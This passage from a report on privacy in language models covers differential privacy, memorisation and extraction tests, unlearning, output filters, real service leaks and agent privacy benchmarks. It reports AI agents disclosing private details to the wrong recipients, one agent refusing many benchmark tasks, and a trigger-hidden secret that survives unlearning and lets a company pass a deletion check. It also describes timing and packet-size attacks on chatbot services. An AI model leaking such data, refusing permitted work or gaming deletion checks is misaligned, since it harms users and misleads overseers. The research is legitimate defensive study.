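Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, on a 13-trillion-token collection it had used for an earlier model, with ε at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The developers ran the standard 50-token memorisation test on about a million samples of the training data. They found no exact matches and no near matches, which they defined as differing by up to 10 percent. All the ordinary Gemma models they compared showed some memorisation.

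VaultGemma is also much less capable than an ordinary model of its size:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (ordinary) | GPT-2 1.5B (ordinary, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says it performs comparably to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 is a newer generation with a better training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

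The finding of no memorisation in VaultGemma depends on which passages are tested. Most text in a random sample occurs only once or a few times in the training data, and models seldom memorise such text anyway. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 percent.

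This does not violate Google's guarantee, which is weak for text that occurs many times. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, and they used no control passages to show how many completions were merely predictable. Some clearly were not, such as the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string of characters with no guessable pattern.

### Secrets that are easy to guess

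Membership is only part of what people want to keep private. An attacker may know that a patient's file was in the data and want the diagnosis. For that case Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove a limit that depends on κ, the chance of guessing the secret without any help from the record:

P(extraction) ≤ δ + e^ε × κ

If ε is again 2 and δ is ignored, the model can raise an attacker's one-in-a-million chance of guessing a phone number to at most 7.4 in a million. If the attacker could already guess a diagnosis one time in ten, the limit is 74 percent, which is little protection. In a small simulation with ε = 1 and four guesses allowed, Che and colleagues recovered an easily guessed secret 41 percent of the time and a secret drawn from 1,024 equally likely values 1 percent of the time, although the same guarantee held for both.

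Repetition weakens this limit as well. At ε = 2, five copies could raise the phone number's probability from one in a million to as much as 2.2 percent. With seven copies, the most that a document in VaultGemma's data could have, the formula gives a value above 1 and so does not limit the probability.

### Private fine-tuning and TRAP

A privacy guarantee covers only the stage of training in which the developers used the private algorithm. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma, which had been privately pretrained, without that algorithm, and it reproduced 45.8 percent of the secrets they had planted fifty times. Similarly, private fine-tuning does not protect data the original model had already memorised.

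The experiment compared ordinary fine-tuning with private training at ε = 5 and with clipping alone, which limits the gradients but adds no noise. Each cell in the table gives the lowest tested number of copies at which at least half of the secrets leaked, followed by the model's accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model | Ordinary | Clipping only | Private, ε = 5 |
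|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 copies; 78.8% | 50 copies; 80.7% | never; 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 copies; 86.5% | 20 copies; 86.3% | never; 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 copies; 74.6% | 50 copies; 78.3% | never; 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | never; 54.1% | never; 63.9% | never; 32.4% |

"Never" means not within fifty copies. Clipping barely reduced accuracy, but it did not reliably prevent leaks. At fifty copies, Gemma 3 leaked 83.3 percent of the secrets with clipping, compared with 61.7 percent without it. No secrets leaked under private training, either in 9,600 attempts or when the researchers sampled ten answers for each.

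The theorem does not explain that zero, because with ε = 5 and fifty copies the formal limit allows practically anything. Private training protected far better against these attacks than anyone can prove. Che and colleagues also found no measurable memorisation in any of the 28 private settings they used to fine-tune a 410-million-parameter model, with ε as high as 16 and up to eight copies. The loss of accuracy in the table may be larger than necessary, because private training needs large batches and Noor and colleagues used the same settings for every method, including batches of only 64 examples.

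A method published in September 2026 gives up the guarantee in order to preserve accuracy. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) began by studying when fine-tuned models memorise sensitive details. Memorisation increased with higher learning rates, smaller datasets and harder tasks, and it kept increasing long after the model had stopped improving on new text. Stopping training at that point helps, but least with rare, unpredictable details, because the bulk of the data determines when average performance stops improving.

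TRAP splits the data into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. The model that the developers will actually use trains on the other half, with a penalty on every token to which it gives much more probability than the reference does. If *p* is its probability for the correct token and *q* is the reference's, the loss for that token is

−log *p* + *w* × max(0, log *p* − log *q* − τ)

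where *w* sets the strength of the penalty and τ is the advantage the model may have before the penalty starts. Both models can learn that an address usually ends in a postcode, so such patterns cancel out. Only one of them has seen a particular patient's address. With *w* = 1, training stops making that token more probable once the model is more than τ ahead.

In one test, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues hid twenty random four-digit numbers among about 2,000 job-application examples. Ordinary fine-tuning memorised the numbers almost perfectly, while TRAP brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with hardly any loss in prediction quality. Differential privacy strict enough to do the same made the prediction error several times larger. TRAP also balanced memorisation and prediction quality better than differential privacy on student essays and medical cases. But with TRAP the model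 learns from only half the data, and the researchers have not tested it against attackers who know about it and adapt. TRAP also does not guarantee a definite limit on what a model can reveal, so it would not suit a hospital that must promise its patients one.

### Audits with planted records

Private training software can have bugs that produce no error message, such as a missing line of code that should have added noise. Developers can check for these bugs with an audit. They invent records, called canaries, put some of them into the training data and hold back others of the same kind as controls. Then they test whether an attacker can use the model's behaviour to tell the two groups apart.

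Under pure differential privacy, any test that flags a share *f* of the controls can flag at most e^ε × *f* of the planted records. If a test flags 30 percent of the planted records and 1 percent of the controls, e^ε must be at least 30 and ε at least 3.4. If there are enough planted records to rule out chance, a claim that ε is 2 would be false. An audit can refute a claim in this way but cannot confirm one, because a better attack might find more leakage. The ε an audit measures is usually well below the proven one. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) attributes the gap partly to auditors who see only the finished model, not the gradients, and partly to proofs that overstate the real risk.

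Random strings make poor canaries because a small fine-tuning run may not learn them and no user would write them. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write canaries at a high randomness setting, which produced odd but recognisable emails. They then compared how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each of 3,000 planted canaries and 3,000 controls. Because the emails contain no real person's data, auditors can read them and repeat them in the training data without exposing anyone.

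Early audits trained a model many times, with and without the canaries. Newer audits plant many canaries in a single training run, which takes far less computation, but *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports that they still detect less than the early ones.

Audits can also mislead. If a canary is easy to guess, its appearance in an answer doesn't prove that the model memorized it. Che and colleagues found that guessing alone reproduced 32.1 percent of their easier canaries and none of the 39 harder ones. Membership inference predicts extraction poorly in fine-tuning too. In Noor and colleagues' tests, an attack separated planted records from controls almost perfectly in several models but did little better than chance at predicting which records the model would reproduce.

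### Unlearning, and why forgotten text returns

European data protection law lets people ask a company to erase their data, but a model may already have been trained on it by then. Unlearning means changing a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. Retraining without those records achieves this exactly but requires repeating the full training run. Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the unwanted text less probable. More careful methods also train on the remaining data to preserve the model's other abilities.

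The changes that unlearning makes to a model's parameters are often too small to survive quantization. Companies commonly use this step to save memory when they run models, rounding each parameter to one of a few values. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how the changes are lost. Suppose parameters range from −0.8 to 0.7 and the software stores them in 4 bits, which allows 16 values spaced 0.1 apart. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.43 to 0.41, both round to 0.4 and the change disappears. When this happens to most parameters, the rounded model is almost the same as the model before unlearning. With 8 bits, the values are about 0.006 apart, so the same change survives.

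Experiments support this account. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Rounding to 8 bits did no harm, but rounding to 4 bits brought back forgotten content even in models that had passed an audit at full precision. No method combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding. A newer technique, from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), does better, but not on every test. After 4-bit rounding, its verbatim memorisation score stayed at about 0.9 on books but rose from 1.1 to 5.8 on news articles.

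Further training can also restore the "unlearned" text. Che and colleagues cite studies in which light fine-tuning on loosely related public data was enough. To show that the model had kept something, an investigator must give the same extra training to a model that never saw the deleted records, as *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends. If the "unlearned" model recovers the material faster than the comparison model, it probably still held traces of it.

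Finally, a check may cover only one way of extracting the text. Che and colleagues planted two secrets in a model, an ordinary memorised one and a hidden one that the model would output only after a particular phrase. They then ran unlearning until both appeared to be gone on a standard check. In one model, the ordinary secret's extraction rate had fallen from 92 to 2 percent. The hidden secret could still be extracted at least 81 percent of the time in every test. Only someone who controls the training can plant such a secret, so this weakness matters most where a company has a motive to pass the check without deleting anything.

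Approximate unlearning can still be useful. On the hospital and financial data that Szep and colleagues used, unlearning and a form of preference training (in which the model learns to prefer answers with personal details masked) balanced privacy and accuracy more consistently than differential privacy. They also leaked less when an attacker sampled 32 answers per prompt. Differential privacy did best on one measure, cutting the reproduction of names from anywhere in the discharge summaries by more than 60 percent, but its results varied a lot between runs. Unlike differential privacy, the other two methods depend on a good list of examples of what to forget.

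### Filters on the model's output

An output filter compares each answer with a list of protected text and blocks or changes anything that matches. If it works correctly, users never receive an exact match longer than a set length, but they may still receive the information in that text. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues showed that a model with a filter that stopped all verbatim copying still reproduced memorised passages in slightly altered form. A user could cause this by asking for a different style, such as capital letters.

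A filter that blocks exact wording does not change the model, which still gives a high probability to the memorised content. When the exact wording is blocked, the next most probable answer is often a close variant. For the passage from *The Great Gatsby* in the previous section, two slightly altered versions had a higher combined probability than the exact text. A filter can catch such variants by looking for shorter matches, but it will then also block common phrases. Comparing wording will not catch an answer that gives a patient's diagnosis in different words. Anyone who can download a model can also run it without the filter.

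Filters nevertheless do things that the other methods can't. A company can add one to a model already in use and block a person's phone number the day that person complains, without retraining the model and with almost no effect on its other answers. Filters also work just as well on text that occurs thousands of times in the training data, where differential privacy's guarantee is weakest. A filter may be the most effective remedy for a publisher worried that a model will reproduce whole chapters of a novel, or for someone whose phone number a chatbot keeps giving out.

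A formal guarantee is useful because it doesn't depend on foreseeing the attack. It covers paraphrases as well as exact copies, and it holds against attackers with any amount of outside knowledge or computing power. Rounding the parameters or training the model further on other data cannot weaken it, whereas approximate unlearning often fails after such changes.

Researchers disagree about whether that is worth VaultGemma's loss of ability. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that verbatim leakage of pretraining data is overrated as a threat, especially for text that occurs fewer than four times. If so, private pretraining gives the strongest protection to the text least likely to leak. The objection is reasonable for models trained once on web text, although models sometimes memorise a passage they have seen only once. It is much less convincing for a hospital that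 fine-tunes a model on its own files. The records are sensitive, the model trains on each one many times, and the hospital knows which records belong to which patient, so it can protect each patient's records as a unit.

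## How one user's data reaches another through shared software

A chatbot can also reveal data it wasn't trained on. If the software that serves many customers at once mixes up their data, one customer may receive another's. Even if the software keeps their data separate, an outsider can use the speed and size of its replies to infer something about what other people have asked.

### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

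The bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations was in how OpenAI's servers fetched stored user data, not in the language model. OpenAI kept frequently needed user information in Redis, a fast data store, so that its servers did not have to query the main database for every request. The servers reached Redis through a pool of connections that all users shared. On each connection, requests went into one queue and answers came out of another, so a server that took the next answer normally got the one to its own request.

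The mix-up happened in four steps:

1. A server sent a request for one user's data over a shared connection.
2. The request was cancelled after it had gone out, but before the server had collected the answer.
3. The connection returned to the pool with the answer still waiting in it.
4. The next request on that connection, on behalf of a different user, collected the leftover answer.

In most cases the leftover data had the wrong type for the new request, and the server returned an error. If the type happened to match, the server treated the data as valid, because the software checked the data's type but not whether it belonged to the right person.

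At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment-related information for 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. The information included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. Some subscription emails went to the wrong people, and subscribers who opened their account page might have seen someone else's details. OpenAI believes very few people's data actually reached a stranger, but it could not rule out cases before 20 March.

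OpenAI fixed the library and added checks that data from the cache match the user who requested them. It also searched its logs for messages available to the wrong person and improved the logging. If every stored item records its owner, an ownership check typically adds only one extra comparison per answer. Unlike a patch for one bug, it also protects against mix-ups whose cause nobody has found yet.

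### Faults of permission and routing

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions about a user's emails, documents and chats. Companies can label emails as confidential and set rules to stop Copilot from using them. In early 2026, Copilot summarised some of these emails anyway. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* attributes this to an error in Microsoft's code that affected the Drafts and Sent Items folders and was first detected on 21 January. Microsoft started deploying a fix in early February.

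Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* includes Microsoft's statement that users had written the affected emails themselves and that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". If so, Copilot summarised people's own mail, and no data passed from one user to another. The rule that failed controls which software may process a message rather than who may read it.

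That still matters to a company that had decided to keep certain correspondence away from AI. A summary might also lack the original email's confidentiality label, making it easier to forward by mistake. A review of who had opened which emails would probably have found nothing wrong, because every user had permission to read them.

In 2025, ChatGPT prompts reached strangers through Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which Google searches brought up their site. Jason Packer, a technology consultant, noticed entries that were far longer than normal searches and looked like requests to a chatbot. He counted about 200, some of them very personal, according to heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*.

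Packer investigated with another consultant, Slobodan Manić. According to TechSpot's account of their explanation, a bug in ChatGPT's prompt box attached a web address to each query, and ChatGPT then ran the combined text as a Google search. Google recorded it like any other search, so owners of sites that ranked for words in the address could read the user's prompt in their Search Console statistics. Packer argued that the prompts would not have appeared there if ChatGPT had used a private interface to Google.

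OpenAI did not directly confirm this account. It said it had fixed a glitch affecting a "small number of search queries", according to BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places*. The total can't be reliably estimated from Packer's count, because a site owner sees only the searches that brought up their own site.

Ordinary misconfiguration exposed the databases of two other AI services, Chat & Ask AI and 302.ai. In such cases an operator leaves a data store open to outsiders, so data can leak even if the software never confuses one user with another.

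### Shared conversations in search results

Most chatbots let users create a link to a conversation. The software copies the conversation to a separate page, which anyone with the address can open. The address is practically impossible to guess, so the page stays private unless the address becomes public, for example when a search engine lists it.

In 2025, ChatGPT's sharing window had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", which was unticked by default. Smaller text explained that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, argues that users could easily misunderstand the option. To understand it, they had to know that a page's address can be secret without the page being protected, that search engines keep an index of pages, and that ChatGPT could control whether its pages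 were included. Many people also click through such windows without reading them. Willison adds that hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it on Google, so a user might reasonably assume that the option meant something else.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI at first considered the label "sufficiently clear". OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the feature had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Shortly before that, Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations on Google, according to The Washington Times (2025). A researcher later collected almost 100,000, including what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Some of these users presumably ticked the box on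 purpose, so the total overstates how many conversations were exposed by accident.

Shared Claude conversations turned up on Google in late July 2026, after Reddit users found a search phrase that listed them. Nolan (2026) writes in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that some reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses. The search results also included artifacts, which are documents and small applications that people make with Claude.

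Anthropic replied that users control what they share, that nobody can guess the links, and that it does not give search engines lists of them. In Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), the company added that a shared page becomes searchable only after someone posts the link where a search engine can see it, such as on a forum. This plausibly explains how Google found the addresses, but not why it was able to list them in its results.

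Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* offers a likely reason. A website can give search engines two different instructions:

- A file called robots.txt tells their crawlers (the programs that visit web pages) which pages not to open.
- A "noindex" instruction, sent with a page, tells them not to list that page in search results.

On 27 July, Claude's shared conversations had both a robots.txt block and a noindex instruction. A crawler that obeys robots.txt never opens the page, so it never receives the noindex instruction. Google can still list the page's address if it finds it on another site, and anyone who clicks on the result sees the whole conversation. Search Engine Journal could not establish whether the noindex instruction was already there when Google first found the pages.

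Anthropic had faced similar reports in 2025, when it told Forbes that it blocked search engines from crawling its site, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. Blocking crawlers keeps a search engine from copying a page's text, but the page can still appear in its results. To keep the page out, a company has to let the crawler in and send it the noindex instruction. Google made a similar mistake in 2023, when shared conversations with its chatbot Bard lacked a correct noindex setting and appeared in search results (Willison, 2023).

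According to TechSpot, Claude told users that "anyone with the link" could view a shared conversation but did not clearly warn them about search engines. Anthropic is right that creating such a link technically makes the page public, but many users think of it as sharing the conversation with one person. A conversation sent only to a colleague can still end up on Google if the colleague posts the link.

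Removing the search results does not fully undo the exposure. By Monday 27 July, the Reddit method no longer brought up conversations, but Axios could still find artifacts, and Nolan found that many of the exposed conversations still opened for anyone with the link. Copies can also survive on the Internet Archive, which preserves web pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 shared conversations there. A Claude user can disable a link by unsharing the conversation, but has to unpublish any artifacts separately.

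Companies could avoid most of this with links that open only for named recipients who have logged in. Sharing would then be less convenient, because every recipient would need an account.

### What a fast answer reveals

A side channel is a measurable by-product of a computation, such as timing or packet size, that reveals information about the data being processed. Prompt caches create one because a model answers sooner when it can reuse stored results for the opening of a prompt. If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a prompt and time the answer. A fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

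In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They controlled both the "victim" and the "attacker" accounts, so they did not need anyone else's data. Their prompts were 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. Two such prompts have less than a 10⁻²⁵ chance of sharing their first 15 tokens by accident.

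For each test, the researchers collected 250 response times in each of two situations. In the first, the victim account sent a prompt, and the attacker account then sent another with the same first 95 percent and a different ending. In the second, the attacker account sent an entirely new prompt. The researchers limited output to one token, so the response time depended almost entirely on how long the model took to process the prompt.

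The times vary with network traffic and server load, so a single fast reply proves little. Gu and colleagues therefore compared the two groups with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*₁(*t*) be the share of replies in the first group that arrived within time *t*, and *F*₂(*t*) the same share in the second. The test looks for the largest gap in the direction that caching would produce:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*₁(*t*) − *F*₂(*t*)]

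For example, if 60 percent of replies to repeated openings arrive within 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 percent of replies to new prompts, the gap at that point is 0.4. Without caching, both groups have the same distribution, and with *n* times in each group, the probability of a gap of at least *D* is roughly e^(−*nD*²). For *n* = 250, a gap of at least 0.28 would occur by chance about three times in a billion. The researchers required a probability below one in 100 million, and a lower one when they ran several versions of a test.

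They found caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of them shared at least one model's cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

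A timing test can miss a service's cache. The researchers could not detect caching from DeepSeek's response times, even though its replies showed that it had used cached results. DeepSeek also kept each user's cache separate.

Gu and colleagues used average precision to measure how well an attacker could recognise cached prompts. Precision is the share of flagged replies that came from the repeated-opening group, and recall is the share of that group that the attacker flags. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and the attack scored around 0.8 on most services with a detectable cache. The score fell towards 0.5 for short prompts or short matching openings, but was fairly stable for prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens.

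An attacker could therefore test whether someone had recently submitted a long document that the attacker already has, such as a leaked draft contract. Reading an unknown prompt is much harder. The attacker would have to guess it one token at a time, and a single wrong token would spoil every later guess. Repeating a measurement helps little, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional cached token and did not manage to extract any prompts.

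Song and colleagues extracted prompts in a 2024 simulation, but under much easier conditions. They ran the attack locally, without network delays, and could clear the cache between attempts. Even so, they needed an average of more than 200 measurements per token. Forms with known text and a few personal details to fill in might be easier targets, since the attacker would have fewer possibilities to try.

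The most direct repair is to give each user a separate cache. Providers can then no longer reuse computation across users, but Gu and colleagues expect this loss to be small because unrelated users rarely send text with the same long opening. A cache for each organisation saves more computation, but it lets an employee test what a colleague has sent. A provider can also delay cached answers until they take as long as uncached ones, which still saves computation but removes the extra speed for customers. After the researchers disclosed their findings in October 2024, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

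### What an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted answers

Chatbots normally send their answers over an encrypted connection. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, or at the user's internet provider, can't read the text but can see when each packet of data passes and how large it is. The usual encryption hardly changes the size:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

Many chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. The packet sizes then show roughly how long each piece of text is. In 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky reconstructed many answers by estimating the length of each token from these sizes and having a language model write plausible sentences with the same pattern of lengths. Cloudflare, which runs AI services for other companies, changed its software in response.

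Response times can also leak information. Some methods for speeding up a model produce easy tokens faster than difficult ones, and Carlini and Nasr showed in 2024 that an eavesdropper can exploit this difference. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used the total time of an answer to estimate its number of tokens, which can reveal, for example, which language a model is translating into.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tried to recognise only the topic of a conversation. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each sent once. They added spaces at random places in every prompt to make each one slightly different, so that caching would not distort the timing. They then recorded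 the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted data and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions. They tested each classifier on 20 of the 100 versions, which they had kept out of its training.

The table shows the best average precision for six of the models. The paper's figure for guessing is 50 percent. The last two columns show the projected share of the eavesdropper's alarms that would be correct if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic and the classifier caught 10 or 50 percent of those conversations.

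| Model and provider | Tokens per message (estimate) | Average precision | Correct alarms, catching 10% | Correct alarms, catching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 91.2% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
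| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

McDonald and Bar Or write that the attack scored above 98 percent on 17 of the 28 models, but their results show only 12 above 98 percent and one at exactly 98.0. Packet sizes alone were enough for the attack to work on most models. On Mistral Large, for example, it scored 100.0 percent with sizes alone and at most 64.3 percent with timing alone.

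The projections are much less certain than they look. The drop from 100 percent to 10.5 or 2.3 percent is what a single false alarm would produce if the test contained 2,343 background conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions. One false alarm among 2,343 scales up to 4.27 for every 10,000. If the classifier catches half of the conversations on the topic, the share of correct alarms is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5%

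If it catches a tenth of them, the same calculation gives 2.3 percent. A figure of 100 percent therefore seems to mean that no false alarm occurred in a fairly small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged one background conversation in 5,000 could easily pass such a test. If one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic, this classifier would raise about two false alarms for each on-topic conversation. If it caught 20 percent of the on-topic conversations, only 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. Microsoft (2025) also cautions that the precision figures are projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

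The experiment also covered only one topic, using single questions and traffic recorded on cloud machines. Because the background questions were on unrelated subjects, it shows little about whether an eavesdropper could distinguish money laundering from a related topic such as tax fraud. Real network traffic could make the attack less accurate, though more data could improve it, as happened when McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with one model. They also expect longer conversations to help the attacker but did not test this.

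There is strong evidence that topics leak, but not that a government could monitor millions of people with hardly any false alarms. A government might accept many false alarms, though, if it used the method only to choose people for closer surveillance. There is no indication that anyone has used the attack outside research, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*. This is weak reassurance because recording traffic leaves no trace on the provider's servers.

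### Hiding the size and timing of answers

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Padding adds random text of varying length to each message, which the user's software discards. Grouping sends several tokens together. Packet injection sends fake messages between the real ones. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

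| Defence | Average precision before | Average precision after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more data to send |
| Groups of five tokens (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, later pieces |
| Packet injection (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times as much traffic |

Grouping worked much better for most of the other models in the simulation, removing most of the risk at five tokens per message. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, was still among the easiest models to attack. Packet injection reduced the score of an attack based on sizes from 90.0 to 72.1 percent for xAI's Grok 3 mini, but made almost no difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

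Microsoft considers the risk that remains after padding on Azure too small to be practical. The score of 92.9 percent is compatible with that view because it comes from a test in which the topic was common. Without padding, Azure's GPT-4o scored 90.1 percent, yet only about 1 percent of alarms would have been correct in the 10,000-to-1 projection. Padding hides sizes but leaves timing largely unchanged, so a better classifier could still make the attack practical again. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would protect users better, but it would use considerably more bandwidth and delay the text.

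McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI added protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, so the scores in the first table do not apply to those companies' current services. Other providers declined to make changes or never replied. Their customers can turn off streaming where the service allows it, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which adds another layer of encryption between them and the local network.

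## Assistants that tell the wrong person without being attacked

An AI assistant can disclose private information even when the software doesn't mix up its users. Suppose a user asks an agent to send her manager a status update. The agent has permission to read her calendar and inbox, which it needs for the update, and to send email. Everything it reads goes into the same context window, including a note about a medical appointment. The model writes a thorough update that includes the note, and the email program delivers it normally. The access rules govern reading and sending separately, and neither covers whether her manager should learn about the appointment.

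A meeting assistant can make the same mistake if it emails the transcript to everyone on the invitation. Anyone who left the call early then receives what the others said afterward.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this kind of failure in her 2004 theory of contextual integrity, under which privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition for passing the information on).

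Take a woman called Ana, who has epilepsy and uses an assistant to handle her correspondence:

| | Message to a clinic | Message to her employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana's assistant, for Ana | Ana's assistant, for Ana |
| Recipient | A neurologist | Ana's manager |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Type of information | Her diagnosis | Her diagnosis |
| Condition of transfer | In confidence, for treatment | In a routine email about an absence |
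| Proper? | Yes | No |

Changing one more parameter can make the second message acceptable. If Ana tells the assistant to disclose the diagnosis so that she can ask for different working hours, her consent becomes the condition of transfer. If the assistant writes only that she has an appointment on Tuesday, the type of information changes. A "confidential" label on the diagnosis can't reflect these differences, because it stays the same whoever receives the message.

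The theory does not specify the norms. People disagree about them, so any test of whether an assistant respects privacy depends partly on who decided which disclosures were wrong.

### What models answer and what they do

The first tests mostly asked models questions. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConfAIde, a test with four tiers of increasing difficulty. In the last tier, which had only 20 cases, a model had to summarise a meeting and list the resulting tasks without revealing what some of the readers should not know.

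In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) compared how language models answer questions about privacy with how they act as agents. They collected 493 improper flows of information from American privacy rules, research papers and an online survey, and described each one by its five parameters. They then used a language model to expand each flow into a short story, and the story into a record of an agent using simulated email, calendar and other tools. In one case, John's calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter, and John asks the agent to help him write to his manager.

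*PrivacyLens* first asked each model whether the disclosure was acceptable, then gave it the agent's record with the last step removed and had it write the final email or message. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet answered almost all the questions correctly, but when writing the message, GPT-4 leaked the information in 26.37 percent of cases and Claude 3 Sonnet in 38.34 percent, according to the project page. Larger models did better on the questions but no better when writing the message. Even with an added instruction to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked in 25.68 percent of cases.

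The researchers designed these worst cases to expose leaks, so the percentages don't estimate how often GPT-4 leaked in daily use. The difference between its answers about privacy and its conduct is more informative, since both came from the same cases. Unlike a request to write an email, a question about privacy draws attention to privacy.

Later benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) therefore had agents do whole tasks. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tested whether web agents use sensitive information only if the task requires it, a principle called data minimisation. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude all tended to use more of it than they needed.

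*CI-Work* (2026) covers workplace agents that have to pass on some facts and withhold others. Privacy violation rates ranged from 15.80 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87 percent for Grok-3. Leakage tended to be higher when agents passed on more of the necessary facts, but the correlation was modest (0.40).

### Results for current models

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, June 2026) reports results for 15 agents in 117 scenarios. Each agent received the contents of six personal apps and an everyday request, then wrote the message or calendar entry to be sent. The researchers had specified what each message or entry had to include and leave out. On average, agents included everything required in 68.8 percent of scenarios and leaked something in 67.9 percent.

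An agent can also avoid leaks by refusing to work. Goel and Gurevych corrected for this by dividing the leakage rate *L* by the share of requests the agent did not refuse:

engaged leakage = *L* / (1 − *R*)

GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8 percent of scenarios, but it refused 41.9 percent of them. Its engaged leakage, which is the leak rate among scenarios it did not refuse, was therefore 0.188/0.581, or 32.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely refused and had an engaged leakage of 14.0 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was best at including the required information, had an engaged leakage of 98.3 percent.

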